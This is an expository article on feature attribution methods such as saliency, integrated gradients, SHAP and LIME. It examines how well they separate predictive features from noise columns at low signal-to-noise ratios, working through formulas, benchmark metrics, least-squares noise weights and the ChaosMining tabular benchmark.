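# Do attribution methods separate predictive features from noise? Tests at low signal-to-noise ratios

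## What attribution methods compute and what a low signal-to-noise ratio means

Feature attribution methods explain a trained machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input feature a score for its part in that prediction. Saliency, integrated gradients and SHAP are among the best-known methods. People use them in credit scoring and medicine, where decisions need reasons and most features in a dataset may be unrelated to the outcome. Researchers find it hard to check whether the scores single out the predictive features unless they generate the data themselves.

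The simplest dataset of this kind has 101 columns. Each column contains independent random draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The target is the square of the first column, y = x₀², and the other 100 columns don't affect it. *ChaosMining* (Shi, Kan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attribution methods, opens with this example. By default, it generates 10,000 rows, adds 100 noise columns beside each formula's input columns, and trains a small neural network on all the columns.

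For a new row whose first entry is 0.8, the trained network might output 0.66, where the true value is 0.64. An explanation that matches the data would give x₀ a high score and every other feature a score of zero. However, the network only approximates the formula. If the extra 0.02 comes from small weights on noise columns, an accurate explanation of the network would give those columns nonzero scores, even though they don't affect the true value.

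Attribution of this sort is post-hoc, because it is done after training and doesn't change the model, and local, because it concerns one prediction at a time. A global method would describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a feature can matter overall but not for a particular prediction. An attribution is also not a causal effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that most methods compute associations relative to some reference, and that these are causal only under assumptions that few studies state.

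### Seven formulas

Let F(x) be the model's output for a row x with d features. For a classifier, F is usually the score of a single class. An attribution method returns a score aᵢ for each feature i. Several methods also need a baseline x′, a reference row that represents the absence of information and is often all zeros.

Saliency is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

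aᵢ = |∂F(x)/∂xᵢ|

Saliency measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the absolute value of the gradient, which discards the direction of the effect. Shi and colleagues define it as the plain gradient.

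Input times gradient multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

This is what feature i would contribute if the slope at x held all the way down to zero. Often it does not hold. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so saliency and input times gradient both return zero, although the output would drop from 1 to 0 if x went back to 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

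aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. With several features, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps (Shi and colleagues use ten).

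DeepLIFT gets a similar result from a single backward pass through the network. In the notation of Ancona and colleagues,

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · mᵢ

where mᵢ is the gradient with one alteration. At each nonlinear unit h, the local slope gives way to the ratio (h(z) − h(z′)) / (z − z′), with z and z′ the unit's inputs under x and under the baseline. One can read the score as integrated gradients in one large step. Ancona and colleagues found the two highly correlated in practice, except in networks that multiply units together, as the gates of some recurrent networks do. There DeepLIFT loses completeness.

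Feature ablation needs no gradient at all:

aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with x′ᵢ in place of xᵢ)

The score is the change in output when the baseline value replaces feature i. Computing it requires one extra run of the model per feature, or per patch if the user ablates an image in patches.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let S be any set of features without i, and v(S) the output one would expect from knowing only the features in S. Then, with the sum over all such sets,

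aᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in expected output when i is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. For a linear model with independent features, it equals wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. Other models require much more computation. With 101 columns, there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of the other features, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so in practice software approximates the value. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted regression to a sample of subsets, and Deep SHAP passes DeepLIFT's multipliers back through the network.

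LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model g around the row and reads the scores off it:

minimise over g:  Σ π(z) · (F(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over randomly altered copies z of the row. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks with the distance D from x, and Ω penalises the complexity of g. If g is linear, aᵢ is its coefficient for feature i, the slope of the best linear approximation to the model near x. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of nonzero coefficients at a value the user picks, so a zero in a LIME explanation may come from the cap rather than the model.

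Suppose the network had learned the opening example perfectly, so that F(x) = x₀² and all the weights on the noise columns are zero. For x₀ = 0.8 and a baseline of zeros (for SHAP, the average over the data), the formulas give x₀ these scores:

| Method | Score of x₀ | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.6 | slope of the square at 0.8 |
| Input times gradient | 1.28 | 0.8 × 1.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.8 × average slope of 0.8 |
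| DeepLIFT | 0.64 | output at 0.8 minus output at 0 |
| Feature ablation | 0.64 | output at 0.8 minus output at 0 |
| SHAP | −0.36 | 0.64 minus the average output of 1 |
| LIME | about 1.6 | slope of a line through points around 0.8 |

None of these scores is a miscalculation. SHAP's score is negative because 0.64 is below the average of y, so ranking features by importance requires taking absolute values first. The only informative column can even score zero, at x₀ = 1 under SHAP and at x₀ = 0 under the other six methods. The noise columns all score zero here, except that LIME may give them small coefficients. LIME fits a straight line, which fits a parabola badly, and in a finite sample the error will correlate by chance with some of the noise columns.

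Saliency scores are slopes. The scores of input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, feature ablation and SHAP also scale with the feature's distance from its baseline, so all five can be called "value-multiplied". Ancona and colleagues show that a feature ablation score equals the feature's value times the average slope as that feature alone moves from zero to that value. LIME's coefficients are slopes if they multiply the feature's value, and value-multiplied scores if they multiply a switch between present and absent.

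Slopes can rank features in the opposite order from scores that multiply each slope by the feature's value. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model of total capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, for someone who puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. The slope for x₂ is about ten times the slope for x₁, but x₁ contributes $105,000 to the total and x₂ contributes $10,000. The investor could use the slopes to decide where to put the next dollar, and the contributions to see how much of the total comes from each investment.

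### The baseline input

Every value-multiplied score depends on a comparison with a baseline, which the user has to choose. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices: all zeros, the mean of the data, rows sampled from the training set, or a reference that suits the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Sundararajan and colleagues advise a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, such as a black image in object recognition.

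The choice of baseline can determine the attributions. Sarpong and Commey take the model x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs between the baseline and the input. The model and prediction are the same in both cases, and both sets of scores are correct for their baselines. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021), an empirical comparison on tabular data, also reports that the baseline can dramatically affect the quality of the attributions.

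The formulas for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation give a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, however strongly the model depends on it. With a black baseline, for example, black pixels score zero. Shi and colleagues use a baseline of zero throughout. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on synthetic tables, uses the training mean, which is also zero because the columns are standardised.

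### Three meanings of a low signal-to-noise ratio

In engineering, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else. Papers on attribution use the term for three different conditions, and a method's success under one is weak evidence that it will succeed under the others.

Shi and colleagues measure SNR by counting features. Their data have a low SNR when a few predictive features, which determine the target, are mixed with many noise features, which have no statistical link to it, and each feature enters through its own channel. In the opening example, the ratio is 1 to 100. The informative column records x₀ exactly, so the difficulty is finding that column among the others.

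Other studies compare the amplitudes of signal and noise within the same feature, as when static covers a faint pattern in a picture. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of image benchmarks, controls this ratio with a parameter α. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) adds Gaussian noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15 and 10 dB. At 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, so even the noisiest of these datasets is fairly clean compared with many measured signals.

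Noise can also be in the target, so that the y the model learns from is partly random even when the features are few and exact. Shi and colleagues treat label noise as a separate condition and set it to 0.01 by default. Katakam adds random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the scores of three classes, then labels each example with the highest-scoring class.

Real fields mix these conditions. Shi and colleagues name finance, clinical settings and scientific research as low-SNR domains. A financial model may have both too many irrelevant features and noisy labels, because few of its hundreds of candidate indicators are useful and its target, such as tomorrow's return, depends mostly on events missing from the data. Clinical tables also tend to include irrelevant measurements, and their outcomes are imperfect. In survival studies, as Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2025) explain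 in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, some patients drop out or the study ends before the event, so the true time to the event is unknown. Electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity from the scalp, is the standard example of low amplitude. If a response of 5 microvolts sits in 20 microvolts of background activity, the ratio of powers is 1 to 16, or about −12 dB, and no choice of electrode removes all the background.

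### Why the tests use synthetic data

On real data, nobody knows the correct attribution scores, so a method's scores can't be checked against them. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test of attribution methods and gave up, because every test they could think of confused faults of the method with faults of the model or with side effects of altering the data. For example, deleting the highest-scored pixels of an image may lower the output merely because the network never saw such an image in training. Counting the attribution inside a box drawn around a butterfly penalizes a method for highlighting the leaf underneath, even though the network may have used the leaf. Agreement between methods is no better as a standard, and Katakam calls it circular because it rewards methods for resembling each other.

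Researchers who write the formula that generates a synthetic dataset know which features enter it, and this gives them a ground truth. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) describe two further advantages of synthetic data in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. Researchers know the full distribution of the data, so they can calculate the exact conditional expectations needed for Shapley values, which they could only estimate from real data. They can also vary one property, such as the correlation between features, while keeping the rest fixed.

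A ground truth may be a set of features or a list of exact scores, and both have weaknesses. The set {x₀} is right for every row of the opening example, but a method that correctly follows its own formula can be penalised for giving x₀ a score near zero when x₀ is near zero. Exact scores avoid this problem, but someone has to choose the formula for them. For his linear task, Katakam uses the absolute value of each feature's weight times its distance from the mean, normalised so that the scores sum to 1. Apart from sign and scale, this is the SHAP value of a linear model, so a method that reports slopes would not match these scores even if the network had learned the task perfectly.

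### Metrics and their chance levels

A benchmark result means little without its chance level, the value that random scores would reach on the same data.

Precision at k is the share of the k predictive features that appear among the k highest scores. Suppose a formula has three predictive features and 100 noise columns. If the top three scores belong to two predictive features and one noise column, precision is 2/3. Random scores would give an expected precision of k/d, where d is the total number of features, so the chance level here is 3/103, or about 0.03. This level varies between tests. The formulas of Shi and colleagues have between one and ten predictive features, which with 100 noise columns puts chance between 0.01 and 0.09. Katakam's linear task has five predictive features among 20, so chance is 0.25. An average precision of 0.5 would be about 17 times chance in the first example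 but only twice chance on Katakam's data.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two regions match, usually in an image, by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If the true region is a square of 32 by 32 pixels and the method's square is the same size but eight pixels too far to the right, they share 768 pixels and cover 1,280, for an IoU of 0.6. The IoU expected by chance depends on how the researcher turns scores into a region. Shi and colleagues place a 32 by 32 photograph on a 224 by 224 background, take as many top-scored pixels as the photograph has, and draw the smallest rectangle around them. Randomly scattered pixels produce a rectangle that spans almost the whole image, so the IoU is about 1,024/50,176, or 0.02. Comparing the scattered pixels directly with the photograph would give about 0.01.

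Noise mass is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on noise features, and lower is better. For random scores it equals the share of features that are noise. This is 0.75 on Katakam's linear and sparse tasks, where 15 of 20 columns are noise, and 0.70 on a third task, where 14 are. A method can do well on precision at k and still have a high noise mass. In the opening example, suppose x₀ scores 0.5 and each of the 100 noise columns scores 0.01. Precision at 1 is perfect because x₀ has the top score. But the noise columns together hold 1.0 of the total 1.5, so noise mass is 0.67. This is far below the chance level of 0.99, but it still means that two thirds of the attribution falls on columns unrelated to y. Precision matters more when the scores are used to select features, and noise mass when they are read as shares of a prediction.

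### What the model used, and what carries information

All of these metrics share an ambiguity about what a score is for. Some readers want to know which features the model used. For example, if a model relied on an irrelevant column, the explanation should reveal this to an applicant who was refused a loan. Other readers want to know which features carry information about the target, regardless of how a particular model used them. Langbein and colleagues describe clinical researchers who hope to identify risk factors for survival, and a column that the model picked up by accident would mislead them.

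Liu and colleagues take from earlier work the distinction between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and they connect it to how SHAP defines v(S). Suppose a table contains a column x₁ with mean zero and an exact copy of it, x₂, and the model F = x₁ does not use the copy. Take a row where x₁ = 0.8. If v(S) is defined by filling in the unknown features independently of the known ones, SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.8 and x₂ a score of zero, which is true to the model. If v(S) is defined as the expected output given the known features, knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, so each scores 0.4. These scores are true to the data, but they wrongly credit x₂ with a role in the model. Conversely, a model can use a suppressor variable, which has no association with the target, to cancel noise in another feature.

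Tests with synthetic data nearly always take their ground truth from the formula that generated the data. They test an attribution method fairly only to the extent that the trained model depends on the same features as the formula. Katakam tries to ensure this by scoring only the rows that the network classifies correctly, because a wrong answer may have come from the wrong features. This filter removes the most obvious mismatches but cannot remove them all, because a network can predict the right class while still relying partly on noise columns. Attribution to those columns correctly describes the network, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

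## Why noise features receive attribution

A noise feature can receive attribution even when the attribution method works perfectly, because training on a finite dataset nearly always gives the feature some weight. This is easiest to see in linear regression, where a short formula gives the size of the unwanted weight, and most attribution methods reduce to multiplying a feature's weight by the difference between its value and a baseline.

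### The weight that least squares gives to noise

Take a table X with n rows and d columns, whose entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The target is y = Xw + ε, where w holds the true weights and ε is random error with standard deviation σ. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared error on these rows:

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

A noise feature has a true weight of zero, so its fitted weight consists entirely of the second term, which reflects how closely the column happens to line up with the random errors. For a given table, the variance of this term for column j is σ² times the j-th diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹. Across random tables of this kind, that entry averages 1/(n − d − 1), a standard result for normal data. Therefore

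standard deviation of a noise feature's weight = σ / √(n − d − 1)

The formula holds when n is larger than d + 1. With thousands of rows and few columns, it is close to σ/√n, so halving the noise weights takes about four times as many rows. As d approaches n, the weights grow very large.

If σ is zero and there are at least as many rows as columns, least squares recovers the true weights and every noise column gets a weight of exactly zero. But σ covers everything in the target that the model can't reproduce, including measurement error, missing causes and, for a linear model, any curvature in the true relationship.

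### What attribution methods do with the weight

For a linear model F(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, the slope for feature i is wᵢ everywhere. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation therefore all return wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline. Integrated gradients averages a constant slope, DeepLIFT has no nonlinear units to adjust, and feature ablation subtracts two outputs that differ only in feature i. SHAP gives wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) when the features are independent, so it matches the others if the baseline is the mean.

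Ancona and colleagues proved this equivalence for input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation with a baseline of zero. Their proof did not cover SHAP. The methods also gave the same results in their test on a shallow network that classified film reviews, because each word contributed to the output almost independently of the others.

Saliency returns |wᵢ| without multiplying it by the input. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, describes that multiplication as a filter that doesn't depend on the model. The filter can make an attribution map look cleaner for images, but in a table of independent random columns it multiplies each weight by a number unrelated to whether the feature is predictive.

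### One signal among 100 noise columns

Suppose one column has a true weight of 0.3, 100 other columns are noise, σ is 1 and the baseline is zero. The figures below are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from a published experiment.

With 1,000 rows, a noise weight has a standard deviation of 1/√898, or about 0.033. Ignoring sign, the largest of 100 such weights is typically about 0.09, or 2.75 standard deviations from zero. The signal's fitted weight is 0.3, give or take 0.033, so saliency practically always ranks it first.

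The predictive feature still receives a small share of the attribution. The average absolute noise weight is 0.8 × 0.033, or 0.027, so the absolute weights of the 100 noise features add up to 2.7. The noise mass is therefore 2.7/(2.7 + 0.3), or 90%, compared with a chance level of 99%.

The value-multiplied methods have a similar noise mass but a worse ranking. The signal's score is 0.3 times its value in the row, and the largest noise score in a typical row is about 0.13. In about 35% of rows, the signal's value lies within about 0.44 of the baseline, so some noise feature is likely to rank first.

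| Training rows | Typical noise weight (standard deviation) | Largest noise weight | Noise ranked first by saliency | Noise ranked first by value-multiplied methods | Noise mass of saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.144 | 0.40 | about 73% of fits | about 90% of rows | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.09 | almost never | about 35% of rows | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.03 | almost never | about 11% of rows | 73% |

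With 150 rows, the largest noise weight usually exceeds the signal's weight, and every method fails. Saliency still ranks the signal first in about a quarter of fits, but only when chance has inflated the signal's weight or kept the noise weights low. No formula applied to this model could reliably do better, because the weights no longer contain the information needed to separate the signal from the noise.

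### The detection threshold

For saliency to find the signal, its weight has to exceed the largest noise weight. With 100 noise columns this requires roughly

|w| > 2.75 · σ / √(n − d − 1)

A weight of 0.3 reaches this threshold at about 186 rows. At that size, the signal ranks first in about half of fits, because its fitted weight varies from sample to sample. With about 350 rows, it ranks first in nearly all fits.

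Value-multiplied methods have no comparable threshold for individual rows. More data shrinks the noise weights, but some rows will always have a signal value close to the baseline. A low score is correct for the signal in those rows, even if a benchmark counts it as a miss. Averaging absolute scores over many rows removes the problem, because each feature's average is then its absolute weight times the same constant, and the ranking matches saliency's. Shi and colleagues measured an advantage for saliency in their tabular tests, which scored individual rows.

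Saliency's advantage in this example depends on all the columns having the same scale. Suppose one noise column has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. Its least-squares weight becomes ten times as large, so the standard deviation of that weight rises from 0.033 to 0.33, and saliency will often rank the column above the signal. The value-multiplied scores don't change, because the smaller values cancel the larger weight. Saliency can therefore rank features fairly only after they have been standardised.

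### Why ranks and shares disagree

Precision at k depends on the largest noise scores, while noise mass depends on their total, which grows much faster as noise columns are added. Suppose the table grows from 100 noise columns to 1,000 and has 1,900 rows, which keeps the standard deviation of each noise weight at 0.033. The largest noise weight rises only from 0.09 to about 0.11, so saliency still ranks the signal first. But the total noise attribution grows tenfold, which raises noise mass from 90% to 99%.

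In the example with 100 noise columns, 186 rows are enough for the signal's weight to match the largest noise weight. Reducing noise mass to 50% would take about 71,000 rows. A method can therefore be good at selecting features at sample sizes far too small for its scores to be read as shares of the prediction.

Noise mass also overstates how far the noise columns move the output. Their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel in the prediction, but noise mass adds up their absolute values. With 1,000 rows, the sum of the 100 noise contributions has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the signal. So the noise accounts for 90% of the absolute attribution but only about 55% of the variance in the output.

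Even 55% is high for a model that predicts this poorly. On new rows, its mean squared error would be about 1.11, slightly worse than the 1.09 from always predicting the average. Saliency can therefore point to the right column even when the model is useless for prediction.

### Model error and explanation error

In the linear example, all the attribution on noise comes from the model. The fitted weights on the noise columns are real, they change the output, and the methods report them correctly. One can call this model error. An attribution method can also add noise of its own, which is explanation error. On synthetic data the two add up:

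returned score − ground truth = (correct score for the trained model − ground truth) + (returned score − correct score for the trained model)

The first bracket is model error and the second is explanation error. Explanation error has several possible causes, and sampling is the easiest to quantify. LIME fits a regression to randomly altered copies of a row, so the least-squares formula applies to LIME too. In this case, σ measures the part of the model's curve that a straight line can't fit.

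Take a perfect model F(x) = x₀² with 100 ignored noise columns, and explain the row with x₀ = 0.8. Let LIME draw 1,000 copies, each column varying around the row with a standard deviation of 1, and give them equal weight with no cap on the number of coefficients. The line has a slope of 1.6 in x₀, and the remaining curvature has a standard deviation of √2. By the formula, the coefficients on the noise columns have a standard deviation of √2/√898, or 0.047. They add up to a noise mass of about 70%, although the model ignores every one of those columns. With 10,000 copies, noise mass falls to about 41%. (These figures are also an original calculation. LIME normally gives nearby copies more weight, which would change them.)

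Gradients can be unstable even without sampling. In the function F = x₀ + 0.01·sin(100·x₁), x₁ never moves the output by more than 0.02, but its slope reaches 1, the same as the slope of x₀. Saliency computes that slope correctly, but the slope is a misleading measure of importance. Ancona and colleagues tested gradient-based methods on Inception V3, a large image classifier. They found that all the methods predicted poorly whether a group of pixels raised or lowered the output, and that the methods' maps contained high-frequency noise.

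Noise features can also receive attribution when a method runs the model on inputs unlike its training data. Feature ablation and the common form of SHAP replace some features and keep the rest. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate feature importance without access to the model, notes that this routinely produces combinations that never occur in practice. Training does little to constrain a network's output for such combinations, so the resulting scores may depend on behaviour that no real row would trigger.

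A ground truth from the data generator can't separate model error from explanation error. It identifies x₀ as the only predictive feature, so a noise mass of 70% counts against the attribution method whether the network has fitted noise or LIME has sampled too few perturbed copies of the input. Telling the two errors apart requires the correct scores for the trained model. In a linear model these follow from the weights, but in a neural network they can't be read off directly.

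Comparing methods on a single network helps somewhat. Katakam trains one network per dataset and applies every method to it, so a gap between two methods can't come from a difference between networks. The gap can still come from how each formula treats the same fitted noise, as with saliency and the value-multiplied methods in the linear example. Another option is to vary the number of training rows and the number of altered copies separately, since more rows reduce model error and more copies reduce LIME's sampling error.

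One can also compare scores with the model instead of the generator. Ancona and colleagues removed random groups of features and measured how well the sum of their scores matched the change in output, using 100 groups for each of about 1,000 inputs. Their example of a handwritten zero shows why a map's appearance is a poor guide. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and feature ablation did not. The map from integrated gradients was also less scattered, so a viewer might have judged it the better explanation. When pixels were removed in order of their scores, ablation's ranking had the larger effect at first, but integrated gradients' ranking had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. The network had apparently used the empty space, although no single pixel in it mattered much.

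### "True to the data" does not mean free of noise

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither explanations true to the model nor explanations true to the data are better in general. They compared the two versions of SHAP on linear models. In their real-data examples, one version worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery.

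When the columns are independent, both versions of SHAP give an overfitted noise column the same score, because the value of one feature provides no information about the others. Neither version corrects the weights that the model learned. Correlated inputs are a different case, because using a suppressor variable can improve a model's predictions.

### Neural networks and irrelevant columns

Neural networks have no simple formula for the weight on a noise column, but theory suggests that ordinary ones are at least as vulnerable to noise columns as linear regression. The theory relies on a property called rotation invariance. Rotating a table replaces each column with a blend of all the columns, without losing information. A learning algorithm is rotation invariant if rotating the training and test rows in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. A network with a fully connected first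 layer has this property if its starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution and it is trained with plain gradient descent, because the first layer's weights rotate along with the data.

Such an algorithm can't treat the original columns as special. It has to learn a target that depends on column 1 as slowly as one that depends on a given blend of all 101 columns, which requires weight on every column. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) proved that in the worst case, a rotation-invariant algorithm needs a number of training examples that grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant features, even if the label depends only on whether a single feature exceeds a threshold.

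For logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. Ng compared this with an L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights and is rotation invariant, by training logistic models on 100 examples with one relevant feature and up to 1,000 features in total. The error stayed low with the L1 penalty but rapidly approached chance level, 50%, with the L2 penalty.

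With uncorrelated columns, an L2 penalty shrinks all the weights in a linear model by the same proportion, so neither the ranking nor the noise mass changes. An L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each weight and stops at zero. In the linear example, subtracting 0.1 would leave the signal with a weight of 0.2 and, in most fits with 1,000 rows, set every noise weight to zero. In those fits, noise mass would fall from 90% to zero without any change to the attribution method.

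Ng's result matters most when examples are scarce. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, extended the problem to tables with more rows than columns. In their setting the target is the first feature plus random error, and the table has m rows for every column. They proved that the expected prediction error of any rotation-invariant algorithm, beyond the unavoidable σ², is at least

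((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m)

Least squares has an expected excess error of σ²/m in this setting, which is close to the bound once m is much larger than σ². Other rotation-invariant algorithms, including the networks described above, can therefore hardly improve on it. Simple algorithms without this invariance can reduce the excess error by a factor of roughly d/log d. One such algorithm writes each weight as a product of two parameters, u·v, and trains both by gradient descent. Small weights then grow slowly and large ones quickly, which favours solutions with few features.

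Stopping training early doesn't keep an ordinary network from learning noise. Warmuth and colleagues calculated how the weights change during training and found that gradient descent learns signal and noise at the same rate. In the same linear problem, Adam and Adagrad, two variants that adjust the step size for each parameter, learned the noise first. Katakam trained his benchmark networks with Adam for 200 passes over the data and without dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting. His networks may well have fitted some noise, but a result for linear models can't establish how much.

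Warmuth and colleagues also tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs. It reached 85% accuracy. When they doubled the number of inputs by adding random noise pixels, accuracy fell to 71%, and the network's weights on the noise pixels were almost as large as those on the image. A version that used products of parameters in the first layer stayed at 85% and gave the image much larger weights than the noise pixels. This is the most direct published link between irrelevant inputs and attribution, because gradients depend directly on the input weights. However, the experiment did not compute attribution scores.

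Classifiers have this problem even when the labelling process is clean, because drawing labels at random from the class probabilities adds enough noise to mislead a rotation-invariant algorithm. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies data with n rows and d columns, in which s features determine the exact probability of each class. An algorithm trained on those probabilities can recover the true weights exactly if there are more rows than columns. When trained on yes-or-no labels drawn from them, a rotation-invariant algorithm has an excess loss of order (d − 1)/n, compared with s·log(d)/n for the version with products of parameters. With one predictive feature, 101 columns and 1,000 rows, these expressions equal 0.1 and about 0.005, ignoring unknown constants.

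Networks show the same weakness on real tables. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared networks with models built from decision trees, which split on one column at a time and so are not rotation invariant. Adding random Gaussian columns widened the trees' lead over simple fully connected networks, and removing uninformative columns narrowed it. Applying a random rotation to the features put the networks ahead of the trees. These results make it likely that a network's attributions will contain more fitted noise than a tree model's on the same table, but the experiments measured only accuracy, not attributions.

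### Tabular foundation models

Unlike most models, which are trained separately for each table, TabPFN is a transformer trained once on millions of synthetic tables. It then reads a new table's training rows as context and makes predictions in a single pass. Uninformative features reduced the accuracy of the original *TabPFN* (2022), as they did for ordinary networks, while the accuracy of LightGBM, a tree-based model, stayed fairly constant. TabPFN's developers suggested addressing this by adding more uninformative features to the synthetic training tables.

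Later evidence from Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, is more favourable. They gave TabPFN 1,500 training rows with two informative features and increased the total number of features from 4 to 512. Its ROC-AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, stayed high throughout, and the two informative features received the most attention inside the transformer. The random columns had SHAP values close to zero in the smallest setting for which the paper reports them, which had six such columns.

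This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how TabPFN's attributions behave among hundreds of noise columns. For tables widened with purely random columns, Hu and Ghelichi report attention, which is not an attribution score. Even if each of 510 noise columns had a negligible SHAP value, the total could be large, as in the linear example. Hu and Ghelichi also found a limit when the extra columns carried information. After they added eight nonlinear transformations of the informative features, one of the two original features dropped out of the top two by SHAP, although predictions remained accurate.

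*TabPFN-3* (2026) tests the newer model on six real datasets with 100 to 320 rows and 1,100 to 22,200 features, mostly from biomedicine. The model predicted well, using an ensemble whose members each use a subset of the features. Least squares has no unique solution for tables of this shape, so good predictions there are an advance on the linear case. But the test evaluated only the predictions, not the attributions, and nobody knows which features in those datasets are predictive.

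## Tabular test: known formulas with added noise columns

The tabular part of ChaosMining extends the example y = x₀², with its 100 noise columns, to 15 formulas and a range of training conditions. Shi and colleagues released the benchmark in June 2024 and submitted it to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Each experiment combines a model, an attribution method and a noise condition, so its result applies to that combination and not to the attribution method in general. The benchmark uses the same design for images and audio.

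The paper's public record lists only the first version. Shi's (2024) doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Davis, *Advances in Explainable AI for Deep Learning*, also includes the benchmark. The closest later tests use different data, so the tabular results appear to come from one set of experiments.

### Fifteen formulas

Six of the 15 formulas have a single predictive feature, such as y = a, y = a² and y = sin(a). The other nine have between two and ten, which they combine through powers, exponentials, logarithms, tangents and products. The formula with three predictive features is

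y = 0.5a³ + 0.75b² + a·c

Shi and colleagues measure precision at k, which they call functional precision. With the default 100 noise columns, the chance level for this formula is 3/103, or about 0.03. Random scores would place at least one of the three features in the top three in about 9% of rows, and all three in about one row in 177,000. Averaged over the 15 formulas, the chance level is 0.038, so even modest precision would be far better than guessing. However, the metric requires knowing k, and someone with a real table wouldn't know how many columns to keep.

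The default model is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. It has three layers and trains on data from a 10,000-row table. The four attribution methods are saliency, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and feature ablation. The last three use a baseline of zero.

These methods require different amounts of computation. For one row of the three-feature formula's table, feature ablation takes 103 extra runs of the network, integrated gradients takes ten gradient calculations, and saliency and DeepLIFT each take a single backward pass. All of them take little computation on a small network, so the difference would matter mainly for wide tables or large models.

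### Eight settings and two findings

Shi and colleagues changed eight settings one at a time and kept the rest at their defaults. Three settings concern the data: the number of noise columns, the number of training rows and the amount of label noise. The other five concern the network and its training: width, depth, learning rate, dropout rate and optimizer.

Their main conclusions were that saliency was the best of the four methods at ranking predictive features above noise, and that attributions were better when the network predicted better. They plot the results as curves without a table of values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

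The least-squares formula for noise weights, σ/√(n − d − 1), suggests that precision should fall with more noise columns, fewer rows or noisier labels, because each increases the weights on noise. Adding columns also lowers the chance level. For the known formula with three predictive features, chance falls from 0.23 with ten noise columns to 0.003 with 1,000. A drop in precision as columns are added is therefore partly due to the harder task, and the explanations may not have become worse relative to chance.

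The formula also suggests that the default conditions are mild. If the default label noise of 0.01 is a standard deviation, it alone would give noise columns weights of only about 0.0001 in a linear regression on 10,000 rows. By comparison, a straight line fitted to y = a² with standard normal columns would miss all the curvature and give the noise columns weights of about 0.014. The model's errors in learning the formula can therefore matter much more than label noise.

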